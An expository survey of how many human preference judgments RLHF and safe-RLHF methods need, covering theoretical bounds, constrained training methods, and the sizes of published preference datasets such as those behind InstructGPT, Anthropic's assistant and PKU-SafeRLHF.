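An AI agent repairing a program may take dozens of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In preference-based reinforcement learning, which deals with such tasks, a person compares two trajectories, or complete records of situations and actions, and says which went better. The standard model of these judgments applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the trajectories' total scores.

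Xu and colleagues gave an early guarantee in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020). It applies to tasks with a finite list of possible situations, called states, and it relies on strong stochastic transitivity, one of the two ranking conditions from the dueling-bandit results. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe that condition as potentially strong. Pacchiano and colleagues, in *Dueling RL* (2021), used linear scores and the logistic formula instead. With S states, A actions and d features, their method needs about

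(S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

pairs of trajectories, leaving out the number of steps and some other factors. The first term is the cost of learning how the environment responds to actions, and the second is the cost of learning what people prefer. The factor κ plays the same role as 1/γ.

In Pacchiano and colleagues' method, a person judges every pair, so both terms count toward the number of human comparisons. Zhan and colleagues noticed that learning what an action does, such as deleting a file, doesn't require human judgment. Their algorithm first explores the environment without feedback and builds a model of it. It then picks pairs of policies that should produce informative differences, runs them, and sends all the resulting trajectories to annotators in one batch. Finally, it fits the scores and computes a good policy. The total number of trajectory pairs stays about the same, but the number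 of human judgments falls to κ²d²/ε².

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 50 features, ε = 0.1 and total scores of at most 1, the formulas give about 50 billion pairs of trajectories but only 23 million human judgments. Researchers can reuse the trajectories to learn several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but each score needs its own judgments.

The number of comparisons increases with the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Zhan and colleagues give every step its own weights, and their full bound grows as H⁵ when regularization is set to the smallest value the bound permits. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the bound by 32.

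The second effect could be far larger. Their κ is 2 + e^(2r) + e^(−2r), where r is the highest total score a trajectory can have. If each step can add at most 0.1 to the score, then r is 1 for 10 steps and κ² is about 91. For 50 steps, r is 5 and κ² is about 485 million. κ² grows this much because the score is assumed to accumulate over steps. If the score depends only on whether the agent caused harm at any point, r need not grow with the length of the task.

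People can also compare two possible actions at a single step. In the version that Zhan and colleagues analyse, the annotator judges each action by how well the task would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The exponential factor depends on how much one wrong action can lower the total reward, which is never more than r and often much less, because a good policy can recover from most mistakes. The total number of comparisons across all steps grows as H³ instead of H⁵.

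This saving is limited for harmlessness. An action such as wiping a database or sending a stranger someone's medical records can't be undone, so the harm from one wrong action may be nearly as large as r. The annotator also has to foresee the consequences of each action, which may be harder than judging a finished trajectory.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) presents a method that learns which actions are better without estimating scores. Its bound grows linearly with the number of states and with the inverse square of the preference gap, much like the bounds for dueling bandits. The bound also grows when some states are hard to reach under any policy. If an agent rarely gets into a dangerous situation, for example, it takes many runs to collect comparisons about what to do there.

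### Why large score differences are expensive

The bounds of Zhu and colleagues apply to a fixed dataset. In online methods, the current policy writes responses, people compare them, and the developer updates the policy before the next round. This improves coverage because people compare the kinds of responses the policy has begun to produce. Until 2025, however, the number of comparisons in the known guarantees for online RLHF still grew exponentially with the range of the scores.

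An example in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows where this comes from. Suppose three responses have scores of 10, 8 and 0, and the starting model nearly always gives the worst one. Some algorithms compare each new response with one from the starting model. The best response loses to the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the second-best about once in 3,000, so telling the top two apart this way takes thousands of judgments. If people compared the top two directly, 88% would pick the better one, and by the single-pair formula 11 judgments would be enough for 95% confidence.

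Li and Yan proved that such algorithms do have this problem, so it is not just a result of loose analysis. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays measurably worse than the best one for about e^R/2 rounds, where R is the range of the scores, or until the starting model has had a fair chance to produce a good response, whichever comes first. When R is 10, e^R/2 is about 11,000 rounds. But if the starting model gives each good response once in 100 attempts, the proved delay is only 100 rounds, so the exponential delay applies only to starting models that almost never behave well.

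Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan constructed a case in which one such algorithm, VPO, keeps comparing two mediocre responses. Its estimates of how both compare with a third, better response are uncertain, but it almost never samples that one. With probability at least 0.16, this lasts for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is now the range of scores the algorithm allows for and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model. If R/β is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds.

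### Removing the exponential factor

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gave the first online bound on the number of comparisons that grows only polynomially with the score range. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, first trains the policy by comparing its responses with those of the starting model. After a fixed number of rounds, the trained policy replaces the starting model in these comparisons, and the process repeats about R times.

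A weak opponent is useful at first, because a policy that beats it nearly every time must be better by at least some fixed amount. The opponent therefore gets stronger with each stage. Once the policy's responses score at most 1 point above the opponent's, the shortfall in score is at most 20R times the shortfall in the chance of winning. This bound has no exponential factor because the policy no longer wins nearly every time. SE-POPO also explores by searching for responses that might win more often, whereas earlier methods searched for responses that might score highly.

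The resulting bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

d R⁷ log(M/δ) / ε²

where M is the number of score functions under consideration. R⁷ is still a steep price. For scores between −1 and 1, R is 2 and R⁷ is 128, slightly worse than the factor of 91 that the proof of Zhu and colleagues gives. For scores between −5 and 5, R⁷ is 10 million, compared with 485 million. The settings and hidden constants differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to when the new method starts to pay.

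In experiments, the gain was small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human annotators. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for the earlier exploration method XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a special exploration step. A separate test supported the explanation, but not the size of the benefit. When one response in each pair always came from the original model, the policy's scores barely improved between the second and third rounds.

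Li and Yan removed the exponential factor differently, by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their bound on total regret after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so reaching an average regret of ε takes about (1/ε)^(β+2) rounds, ignoring other factors. With β near zero this is the usual 1/ε², but with β = 1 it is 1/ε³, or ten times as many rounds at ε = 0.1. They conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. Their proof covers only a fixed set of responses with no prompts. Chen and colleagues allow prompts, but their guarantee requires the penalty weight to shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

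Both results favour comparisons between responses of similar quality. Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons from its latest chat models is consistent with this, although Meta did so for practical reasons and did not use these algorithms. Neither result lowers the bound for a developer limited to a fixed dataset.

### What a penalty for leaving the starting model saves

The penalty in RLHF is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training maximizes the policy's average score minus 1/η times this divergence, so a small η means a strong penalty. Zhao and colleagues showed that, with this penalty, the number of comparisons needed can grow as η/ε rather than 1/ε².

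Without a penalty, a small error in the scores can make the policy switch completely from one response to another, and the loss is proportional to the error. With a penalty, the best policy spreads probability across responses and shifts it gradually as the scores change. Near the optimum, a small shift adds little loss, and the total loss is at most η times the average squared error. Since the squared error shrinks as 1/n, the number of comparisons n needed to bring the loss down to ε grows as η/ε.

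The saving only appears when ε is smaller than the penalty weight 1/η. Zhao and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for small ε, which grows as η/ε or 1/ε², whichever is smaller. Li and Yan cite penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At a weight of 0.02, η is 50:

| Accuracy target ε | 1/ε² | η/ε with η = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 25,000 |

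These entries show only how the count grows, leaving out the number of features and all other factors. At ε = 0.1, the target in the earlier calculations, the penalty does not reduce the count.

The method behind the upper bound has two stages. People first compare responses from the starting model, and the developer trains an intermediate policy on the results. People then compare responses from that policy, and the developer refits the scores to all the data. The first stage needs about η²D² comparisons and the second about η/ε, each multiplied by further factors. Poor coverage therefore adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

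With D² = 4,096 and η = 50, the first stage still needs more comparisons than the second unless ε is below about 0.000005. The number of comparisons in both stages also includes a factor of e^B, where B is the highest possible score, so it still grows exponentially as the possible score differences get larger.

Here ε measures the distance from the best *penalized* policy, which may itself be harmful. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response to 10% of some type of request, the safe response scores 0.3 higher, and the penalty weight is 0.1. The best penalized policy multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e^(−0.3/0.1), or about 0.05, so it still gives the harmful response about 0.55% of the time, or once in 180 requests. More comparisons would bring the trained policy closer to that rate, but only a weaker penalty or a larger score difference would lower the best penalized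 policy's rate.

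## Adding a harmlessness limit

The calculations so far used a single score for each response, so enough helpfulness could make up for any amount of harm. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it. This requires more judgments per response, because people judge helpfulness and harm separately. It also requires harm labels, which set the zero point for the limit.

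### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF combines harm labels on single responses with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a pair of responses, ordinary RLHF needs one comparison, while Safe RLHF needs two comparisons and two labels. The labels add relatively less when a prompt has several responses, because each response needs only one label, however many pairs it appears in. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt. Four responses form six pairs, which take 12 comparisons and 4 labels in Safe RLHF, compared with 6 comparisons in ordinary RLHF.

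Separating the questions made them easier to answer. Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of harmlessness comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. If all pairs were equally hard, the single-pair formula would give 16 judgments per pair for helpfulness, 19 for harmlessness and 26 for an overall preference, at 95% confidence. Answering the two questions separately would then take 35 judgments per pair, about a third more than giving one overall preference.

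The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels train the cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Each label adds a penalty that grows as the score moves towards the wrong side of zero. For a response labelled harmful, a score of 2 adds a penalty of 0.13 and a score of −0.5 adds 0.97.

During reinforcement learning, the policy should earn the highest average reward it can while its average cost stays at or below a threshold. Safe RLHF combines the two into one training signal, the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the penalty weight λ as training goes on:

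ln(new λ) = ln λ + α λ × (average cost − threshold)

With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.04, an average cost 0.5 above the threshold raises λ by about 2%, and one 0.5 below lowers it by about 2%. Training therefore gives harm more weight while the policy is over the limit and less once it is well under it. The average cost comes from the cost model's scores, so this adjustment needs no further human judgments.

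Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two. By the logistic formula, a response with a cost of −3 has a 4.7% chance of getting a "harmful" label. The stricter threshold leaves some room for errors in the cost model, but the researchers did not derive it from an error rate.

They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than the adjustable weight did, with GPT-4 as the judge. All this evidence is experimental, and the paper has no formula for how many human judgments the method needs.

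### A limit that holds on average during training

In April 2026, Liu, Kline and Wei gave a guarantee in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setting, an agent acts over many steps and earns a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score at each step. Later steps count for less, and the agent's total harmlessness score must reach a fixed minimum.

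Their main algorithm doesn't train a reward model or a cost model. In each round, for each combination of a state and an action, it runs the current policy twice, once starting with that action and once letting the policy choose. M people say which of the two trajectories is more helpful and which is more harmless. The algorithm then inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into score differences, so a 73% vote for one trajectory becomes a difference of about 1. The same number of people also label an ordinary trajectory as harmless or not, and the algorithm uses the share of "harmless" votes to estimate how far inside the limit the policy is. It then uses these estimates to update the policy and the penalty weight.

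After T rounds, both the shortfall in helpfulness and the violation of the limit are at most of order

1/√T + √(log M / M)

plus an error that shrinks exponentially as the trajectories get longer. Bringing both terms down to ε takes about 1/ε² rounds and, up to a logarithm, 1/ε² people per question. With |S| states and |A| actions, each round has about 2|S||A| questions, so the total number of judgments is of order

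|S||A| / ε⁴

Liu and colleagues simulated a small problem with 10 states and 4 actions, which gives 81 questions per round, including the harm label. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 810,000 judgments, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies that by 16, to about 13 million. In a language model, a state is a prompt together with the conversation so far, so |S| is far too large for the formula to be useful in setting a budget. The formula does show that the number of judgments grows faster than the 1/ε² of the earlier bounds. Part of the increase comes from this method, which collects new judgments in every round instead of reusing old ones.

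Asking about every state and action is impractical, so Liu and colleagues also analysed a variant that compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy. Their error bound implies that this variant needs about d¹⁰/ε⁸ judgments, where d is the number of trainable parameters.

Both guarantees apply to the average over all the policies that training goes through, not to the final policy on its own. If half of these policies exceeded the limit by 0.3 and the other half were 0.3 inside it, the average would meet the limit exactly. A developer could achieve the guaranteed average by picking one of the policies at random for each conversation.

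### Keeping every policy within the limit

Meeting the harmlessness limit on average provides little reassurance if intermediate policies can do damage. Developers sometimes test or deploy a model before training ends, and an agent that learns by acting in a real computer system can delete files during training.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy run during training within the limit, including the altered copies that produce responses for comparison. The limit still applies to a policy's average, so single responses can be harmful. The method also needs a starting policy that the developer already knows is within the limit.

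It works by adding a "log barrier" to the goal. The policy maximizes

helpfulness + η × log(margin)

where the margin is the distance between the policy's average harmlessness and the minimum, and η is a small constant. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin approaches zero, and this pushes the policy away from the limit with a force proportional to η/margin. With η = 0.05, the force is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05.

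Each round has three steps:

1. People label responses from the current policy as harmless or not. The algorithm estimates the margin from these labels and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm alters the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions and generates a new response with each altered copy. People say whether the new response is more helpful, and whether it is more harmless, than the original one. These comparisons show which direction is an improvement.
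3. The policy moves in the best estimated direction, but only so far that no margin can lose more than half its value.

In the second step, each pair of responses is generated with the same random numbers, so the two are identical until the altered policy first makes a different choice. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

### Why the count grows as ε⁻⁸

The policy's margin from the limit can be as small as a constant times η, and η has to be proportional to ε for the final policy to be nearly optimal. The formula divides by this margin, so small errors in the margin have large effects when the policy is close to the limit.

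Suppose η and the margin are both 0.1, so the force is 1. If the estimated margin is 0.09 instead, the force becomes 1.11, an error of 0.11. The proof allows an error of only η/4, or 0.025, so the margin has to be right to within about 0.0025. Halving both η and the margin to 0.05 shrinks the allowed error in the margin by a factor of four, to about 0.0006, so margins need accuracy ε². The estimated directions need only accuracy ε, because their errors don't grow in this way.

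The table breaks down the resulting upper bound, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| What people judge | Items per round | People per item | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm labels, for the margin | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁸ |
| Comparisons, for the direction | d³ε⁻³ | d²ε⁻² | ε⁻² | d⁵ε⁻⁷ |

Estimating an average to within ε² takes about 1/ε⁴ responses. Each response also needs several judges, because turning a share of votes into a score introduces a bias that shrinks only with more judges per response. An earlier method needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories when the learner receives numerical scores directly. Chen and colleagues match that number of trajectories and attribute the extra factor of ε⁻² to the use of human feedback.

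For any realistic target, comparisons make up most of the total, and halving ε multiplies the total by about 128. With 8 parameters and ε = 0.1, the comparisons account for about 330 billion judgments and the labels for 100 million. Halving ε multiplies the label term, ε⁻⁸, by 2⁸ = 256, but this leading term is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for 8 parameters.

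The omitted constants are also large. The label term contains a factor of 1/c⁶, where c depends on the problem and on the number of separate limits. In the best case, this factor is about 3 million with one limit and about 4 × 10¹⁷ with two. The formula would give no usable number for a developer who wanted a separate limit for each of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF.

These results are all upper bounds, and neither paper shows that any method needs that many judgments.

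### A test with 157 million simulated judgments

Chen and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters. They froze the model and trained an add-on with 8 parameters. They used 512 labelled response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to find useful directions for these parameters. When they chose directions without using the labels, changing the parameters altered almost every response but barely affected helpfulness or harmlessness.

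No people took part in the training. The researchers used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF to give each response hidden scores, and drew simulated votes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Each round had 512 pairs with two questions each and 1,024 responses to label, all with 256 simulated judges. Over 300 rounds, this comes to

300 × (512 × 256 × 2 + 1,024 × 256) ≈ 157 million judgments

Half of the annotations were comparisons and half were harm labels. The baseline in this test was the variant of Liu and colleagues' method that uses altered copies of the policy. Both scores ran from 0 to 5, and the starting policy had a helpfulness of 2.39 and a margin of about 0.89.

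| | Log barrier | Rival method | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with an estimated violation | 0% | 43.5% | 91.7% |
| Smallest estimated margin | +0.025 | −0.51 | −1.03 |
| Helpfulness over the last 100 rounds | 2.74 | 2.94 | 3.52 |

Most of the rival's violations were real, since 31.3% of its policies exceeded the limit by more than two standard errors. The log-barrier method may also have slightly violated the limit, because its smallest estimated margin was 0.025 and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.05. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the researchers replaced its error allowances with narrower ones estimated from the data.

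A developer who cares only about the final model could run the rival method and keep a policy that is within the limit. Such policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, so keeping every policy safe lowered helpfulness by about 0.12 points on the five-point scale. That loss may be acceptable for an agent with access to real systems. It is harder to justify for a chat model whose training responses only annotators read, especially if setting eight parameters takes 157 million judgments.

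### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Harm limits are easier to enforce when they are set relative to a trusted baseline, such as the existing model's response. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) studies such a limit for a learner that shows users two responses at a time. Each response's score is its chance of beating the best one available, so the highest possible score is 0.5. At every point, the total score of the better response from each pair shown so far must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total over the same number of rounds. If the baseline scores 0.4 each time and α is 0.05, the better response must average at least 0.38.

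This requires no harm labels, because the score depends only on differences between responses. The learner must know the baseline's score or bounds on it, however. The algorithm looks for the most informative pair and shows it only if a cautious running total stays above the requirement. Otherwise, it pairs the baseline with an informative partner. Comparing the baseline with itself would also be safe, but the learner would learn nothing from it.

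When scores are weighted sums of d features, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

d√T / κ + Δ d² / (κ² α² s²)

Here κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score differences, Δ is the largest gap between the baseline and the best response, and s is the lowest score the baseline can have. The first part comes from ordinary learning. The second part is added by caution, and it doesn't grow with T because the algorithm eventually stops needing the baseline.

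The bound can be large even though it does not grow. With 10 features, score differences of at most 1, α = 0.05 and s = 0.4, it allows about 6.5 million rounds with the baseline, leaving out constants and logarithms. Simulations suggest a much smaller loss from caution. Over 10,000 rounds with 10 features, the cautious algorithm had 39% more regret than the unrestricted one and never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's total. The unrestricted algorithm dropped to 83.9% and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. However, Deb and colleagues tuned both algorithms outside the range that their theorem covers. They also leave open how much any method must lose by being cautious.

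The guarantee suits a search engine or recommender system better than it suits harmlessness. It counts only the better response in each pair, so the other can be arbitrarily harmful, even though a user may read both. It also lets good rounds offset bad ones. With a baseline at 0.4 and α at 0.05, ten rounds that include the best response build up a surplus of 1.2, which is enough to allow three rounds in which both responses are almost certain to lose to the best one.

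### Testing the finished model

A developer can also leave training mostly as it is and refuse to accept a model that fails a test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this with a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, it adds a safety allowance to the average cost so that the model is more likely to pass later. It then generates responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model, and computes an upper confidence bound on the average:

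average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where m is the number of test responses and t is about 1.645 for 95% confidence with a large m. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. The chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most δ, the failure probability.

The cost model does all the scoring, so the test needs no human judgments and a developer could run it on a million responses. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the tested model's true average is 0.2 inside the limit, it typically takes about 610 responses to show that the model is within the limit. A model only 0.1 inside the limit needs about 2,400.

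For the same reason, the guarantee applies only to harm as the cost model scores it. The limit also depends on an arbitrary zero point, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the harm labels that Safe RLHF uses. Subtracting a constant from every cost could therefore turn a failing model into a passing one.

### If the labels or the cost model are wrong

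A 95% or 99% guarantee accounts for the chance that the developer sampled unrepresentative responses or judges, but not for errors that all the samples share.

The cost model is one source of such errors. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, it gave about one in seven test responses a cost with the wrong sign. These errors do little damage if they cancel out, but training favours responses with low estimated costs, which include harmful responses whose costs the model underestimates. If the model underestimates the average cost of the final policy's responses by 0.5, a policy that appears to be 0.3 inside the limit is actually 0.2 outside it. Scoring more responses with the same model would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

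A change in users can have a similar effect. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and penalize harmfulness when choosing among its responses. They set the penalty weight on a small sample of prompts and warn that the weight may be wrong if users' prompts differ from that sample.

The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues avoid the cost model because people label the current policy's own responses in every round, but they depend on people applying the limit as the developer intended. In the language-model test, the log-barrier policy settled at a margin of about 0.17. If the judges had been slightly lenient, calling a borderline response harmless 55% of the time instead of 50%, the same leniency across all responses would have raised each estimated score by 0.2. The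 policy would then have settled about 0.03 outside the limit while its estimated margin stayed positive, and adding more judges with the same leniency would not have revealed the error.

With a trusted baseline, the equivalent risk is that the baseline is more harmful than the developer believes. The learner may then be nearly as harmful as the baseline and still meet its requirement.

Even with perfect labels, a limit on average harmlessness can permit severe harm. The language-model test required an average of at least 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. A policy could just meet that minimum by giving almost perfectly safe responses 45% of the time and the worst possible ones 55% of the time. A stricter minimum would rule out that policy but still allow rare severe harm. Replacing one perfectly safe response in 10,000 with the worst possible one lowers the average by 0.0005, about a hundredth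 of the standard error in that test.

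## How much preference data developers have collected

The test of the log-barrier method used about 157 million simulated judgments. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for *Llama 2*, less than 1% as many, and most other collections with published counts are much smaller. Usually only some of the comparisons in a collection concern harm.

### From simulated robots to chat models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, with a separate reward model for each task. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari agents used 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. One beat a conventionally trained agent at the driving game Enduro, but another never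 got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

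OpenAI then moved from one task to general instructions. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts. When a user asked for something harmful, the contractors were to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. When prompted to be respectful, the trained model still produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

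| Project | Year | Human comparisons | Of which about harm | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | None | Short video clips | Robots nearly matched training on the true score |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | None | Summaries of Reddit posts | Preferred to human-written summaries 61% of the time |
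| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | No separate set | Four to nine responses to a prompt | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | About 162,000 | About 44,000 | Two responses at each turn of a conversation | Much less harmful than a model trained only to be helpful |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Included in the total | Two responses, often late in a conversation | Reward model accuracy still rising with more data |
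| PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji and colleagues) | 2024 | 166,800 entries, made with help from GPT-4 | 83,400 or 166,800, depending on how one reads the total | Two responses to a prompt, usually a harmful one | More harmless than the untrained model in 87–94% of contests |

The results use different measures, none of which is a rate of harmful responses, so the table can't show how many comparisons it takes to reach a given level of harmlessness.

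Meta's total is the largest, but it covers both helpfulness and safety. To train the safety reward model, Meta combined all its own safety comparisons with Anthropic's harmlessness data, then added enough helpfulness comparisons to make up 10% of the mix. These helpfulness comparisons helped the model rank pairs in which both responses were safe. Accuracy was still improving when Meta stopped collecting data, so Meta expected more annotation to help.

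### Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons

Bai and colleagues collected their data in three stages as their models improved. In the second stage, an early reward model picked the best of several responses, usually 16, before the crowdworker saw it. In the third stage, they used models trained with RLHF and updated them roughly every week for about five weeks.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
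|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best responses picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The red-teaming comparisons come from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour. About 95% of these comparisons involved the starting model and none involved a model trained with RLHF. This is a serious gap because the harmlessness of the later models was what mattered. During the final round of training, the policy did not seem to get better at favouring the less harmful response in held-out pairs. The researchers instead suspected that this was because too many of the training prompts were about helpfulness.

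The 118,000 helpfulness comparisons could not substitute for the scarcer harm comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, because a full answer to a dangerous request looks more helpful than a refusal. A reward model trained on both kinds of data could learn to judge both qualities. Because there were fewer harm comparisons, giving each one two or three times the weight of a helpfulness comparison raised the average accuracy across the two test sets.

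To see whether more data or a larger model was the better investment, the researchers fitted a formula to the helpfulness results:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the formula gives these values for the largest reward model, which had 52 billion parameters:

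| Helpfulness comparisons | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.4% |
| 20,000 | 69.5% |
| 40,000 | 70.5% |
| 80,000 | 71.5% |

In Anthropic's formula, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds about one percentage point to the reward model's accuracy if the logarithm is natural, but less than half a point if it is base 10. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries, which supports the natural logarithm. Doubling the reward model's size added 1.8 points in their study, but adds only about half a point in Anthropic's formula.

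By the same formula, raising accuracy by five points takes 28 times as much data, or about 2.2 million comparisons instead of 80,000. That is far outside the range the researchers tested, so the figure is only an illustration of how slowly accuracy rises with more data.

Bai and colleagues did not publish a formula of this kind for harmlessness. Accuracy on the mixed data also rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size, but less regularly. They thought this was because the red-teaming conversations were so different from the rest. Developers can therefore only guess whether the helpfulness formula applies to harm comparisons.

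The formula also describes reward models that the researchers had trained on comparison pairs made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any of the 162,000 judgments. A team that skips this step might need more human comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF contains

Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Ji and colleagues instead wrote detailed definitions for PKU-SafeRLHF and collected far more absolute labels. The dataset has:

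- 44,600 prompts
- 265,000 responses, each labelled safe or unsafe
- 166,800 preference entries
- 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs and privacy violation
- three levels of severity, from minor to severe

Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, following examples and guidelines for each category. Small Llama models then wrote the responses. To make each pair informative, the researchers generated ten candidates for the second response, kept the three least similar to the first, discarded any that were garbled, and picked one of the rest at random.

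As in Safe RLHF, a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators labeled each unsafe response with its risk categories and a severity level. They then compared pairs of responses on helpfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. Under the guidelines, they were to rank the two responses for harmlessness even when both had the same severity level.

It is unclear what the figure of 166,800 counts. In one place the paper uses it for two types of preference data combined, one with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and the other with a single overall judgment. In another place it is the number of response pairs. If the researchers added the two types together and every pair received both, there are 83,400 distinct pairs. If there are 166,800 pairs and each received all three judgments, the annotators made about 500,000 comparisons.

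The 44,600 prompts also have to cover 19 categories of harm and three severity levels, an average of about 780 prompts per combination. The distribution is uneven, and a few combinations, such as severe copyright infringement, have no examples by definition.

Ji and colleagues used the 265,000 labels to train a classifier that could filter a chatbot's responses. It correctly judged whether a response was safe 93% of the time, but it gave the correct severity level to only 64% of the severe cases.

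They also used the preference data to train three small language models. With separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained models beat the originals on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of head-to-head comparisons. With a single overall judgment per pair, the figures were 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. Separate judgments improved the first model's result by only 0.4 percentage points, but improved the other two by more than 5 points each.

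The older *BeaverTails* data gave weaker results, with harmlessness win rates of 83.7%, 63.8% and 77.1%. In head-to-head tests, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were more harmless than models trained on *BeaverTails* 87–92% of the time. The two datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotation process, so these tests can't show which difference was responsible.

### How the same data can give different counts

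The InstructGPT figure of 33,000 is the number of prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine responses to each one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset could therefore be described as 33,000 rankings or as between 198,000 and about 1.2 million pairs.

The 36 pairs produced by ranking nine responses are not independent, since ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, about half the number of pairs. The real amount is lower because a contractor who misreads the prompt may get many of the pairs wrong at once.

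Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem. When they shuffled all the pairs together and treated each one as a separate data point, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Lambert adds that averaging over those pairs stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training.

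Comparisons from the same conversation are similarly dependent. Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons, so the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons come from roughly 11,000 conversations. Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers also produced some 80% of the data. A large set of comparisons can therefore reflect a modest number of situations and the opinions of a few people.

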